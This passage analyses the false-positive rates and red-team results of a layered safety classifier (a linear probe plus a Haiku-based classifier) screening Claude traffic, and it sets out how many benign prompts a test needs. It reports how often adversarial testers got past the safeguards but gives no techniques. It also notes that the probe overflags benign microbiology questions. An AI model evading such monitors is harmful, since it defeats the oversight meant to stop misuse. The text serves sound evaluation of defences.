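Cunningham and colleagues measured how often their system flagged production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A linear probe scored every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using activations from all layers. If the score passed a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decided whether to flag it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries.

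The paper does not report how many of the flagged queries were harmful, so the 0.05% is not a measured false-positive rate. But false alarms are a subset of all alarms, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05% when attacks are rare. In the example with 100 attacks per million prompts, the system would flag 500 prompts, of which at most 100 (20%) could be attacks. The probe would refer 55,000 prompts to the second classifier, and fewer than 0.2% of them would be attacks even if they included all 100. The second classifier therefore removes most of the probe's false alarms.

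Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system. However, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the 0.38% as an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it as not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier system, it flagged 0.073% of production traffic. Two of their intermediate systems flagged 0.036% and 0.038%, less than the final one. The final system's clearer advantage is that it uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the more compute-intensive of these two.

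An average over all traffic can also hide a high false-positive rate for a small group of users. The researchers set their probe and their other classifiers to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, but the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If microbiology questions made up 0.5% of traffic and accounted for all the false positives, an overall false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean that the system flagged 10% of those questions.

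Adversarial testers found one serious way around the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. This is encouraging but weak evidence of an improvement. If attempts were independent and the earlier rate still applied, there would be at most one success about 12% of the time.

### How many benign prompts a test needs

By the 3/n bound for error-free tests, supporting a false-positive rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent benign prompts without a single false alarm. The table shows what different rates would mean if 1 prompt in 10,000 were malicious and the probe caught every attack:

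| False-positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are right | Benign test prompts needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 300,000 |

A developer should plan to test more than the minimum number of prompts. A probe with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 0.01% would get through 30,000 prompts without a false alarm only 5% of the time. If the test produces one false alarm, the developer needs about 47,000 prompts to support the same 0.01% limit, and if it produces three, about 78,000. Measuring a rate near 0.01% to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 false alarms, and therefore about a million prompts.

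Google's 33,132 short benign test prompts would have been just enough to support a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but only if the probe flagged none of them. Its 812 long benign prompts can't support a rate below about 0.37%. Every false-positive rate reported for the benign multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of them. If so, each false alarm would change the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

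If 1 prompt in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 30,000 prompts from real traffic will contain about three attacks, and a perfect probe would flag them. Counting these as false alarms would make the probe fail the test, so someone has to check every flagged prompt by hand. Even then, 30,000 everyday chats would provide little evidence of how often the probe flags a microbiologist's legitimate questions.
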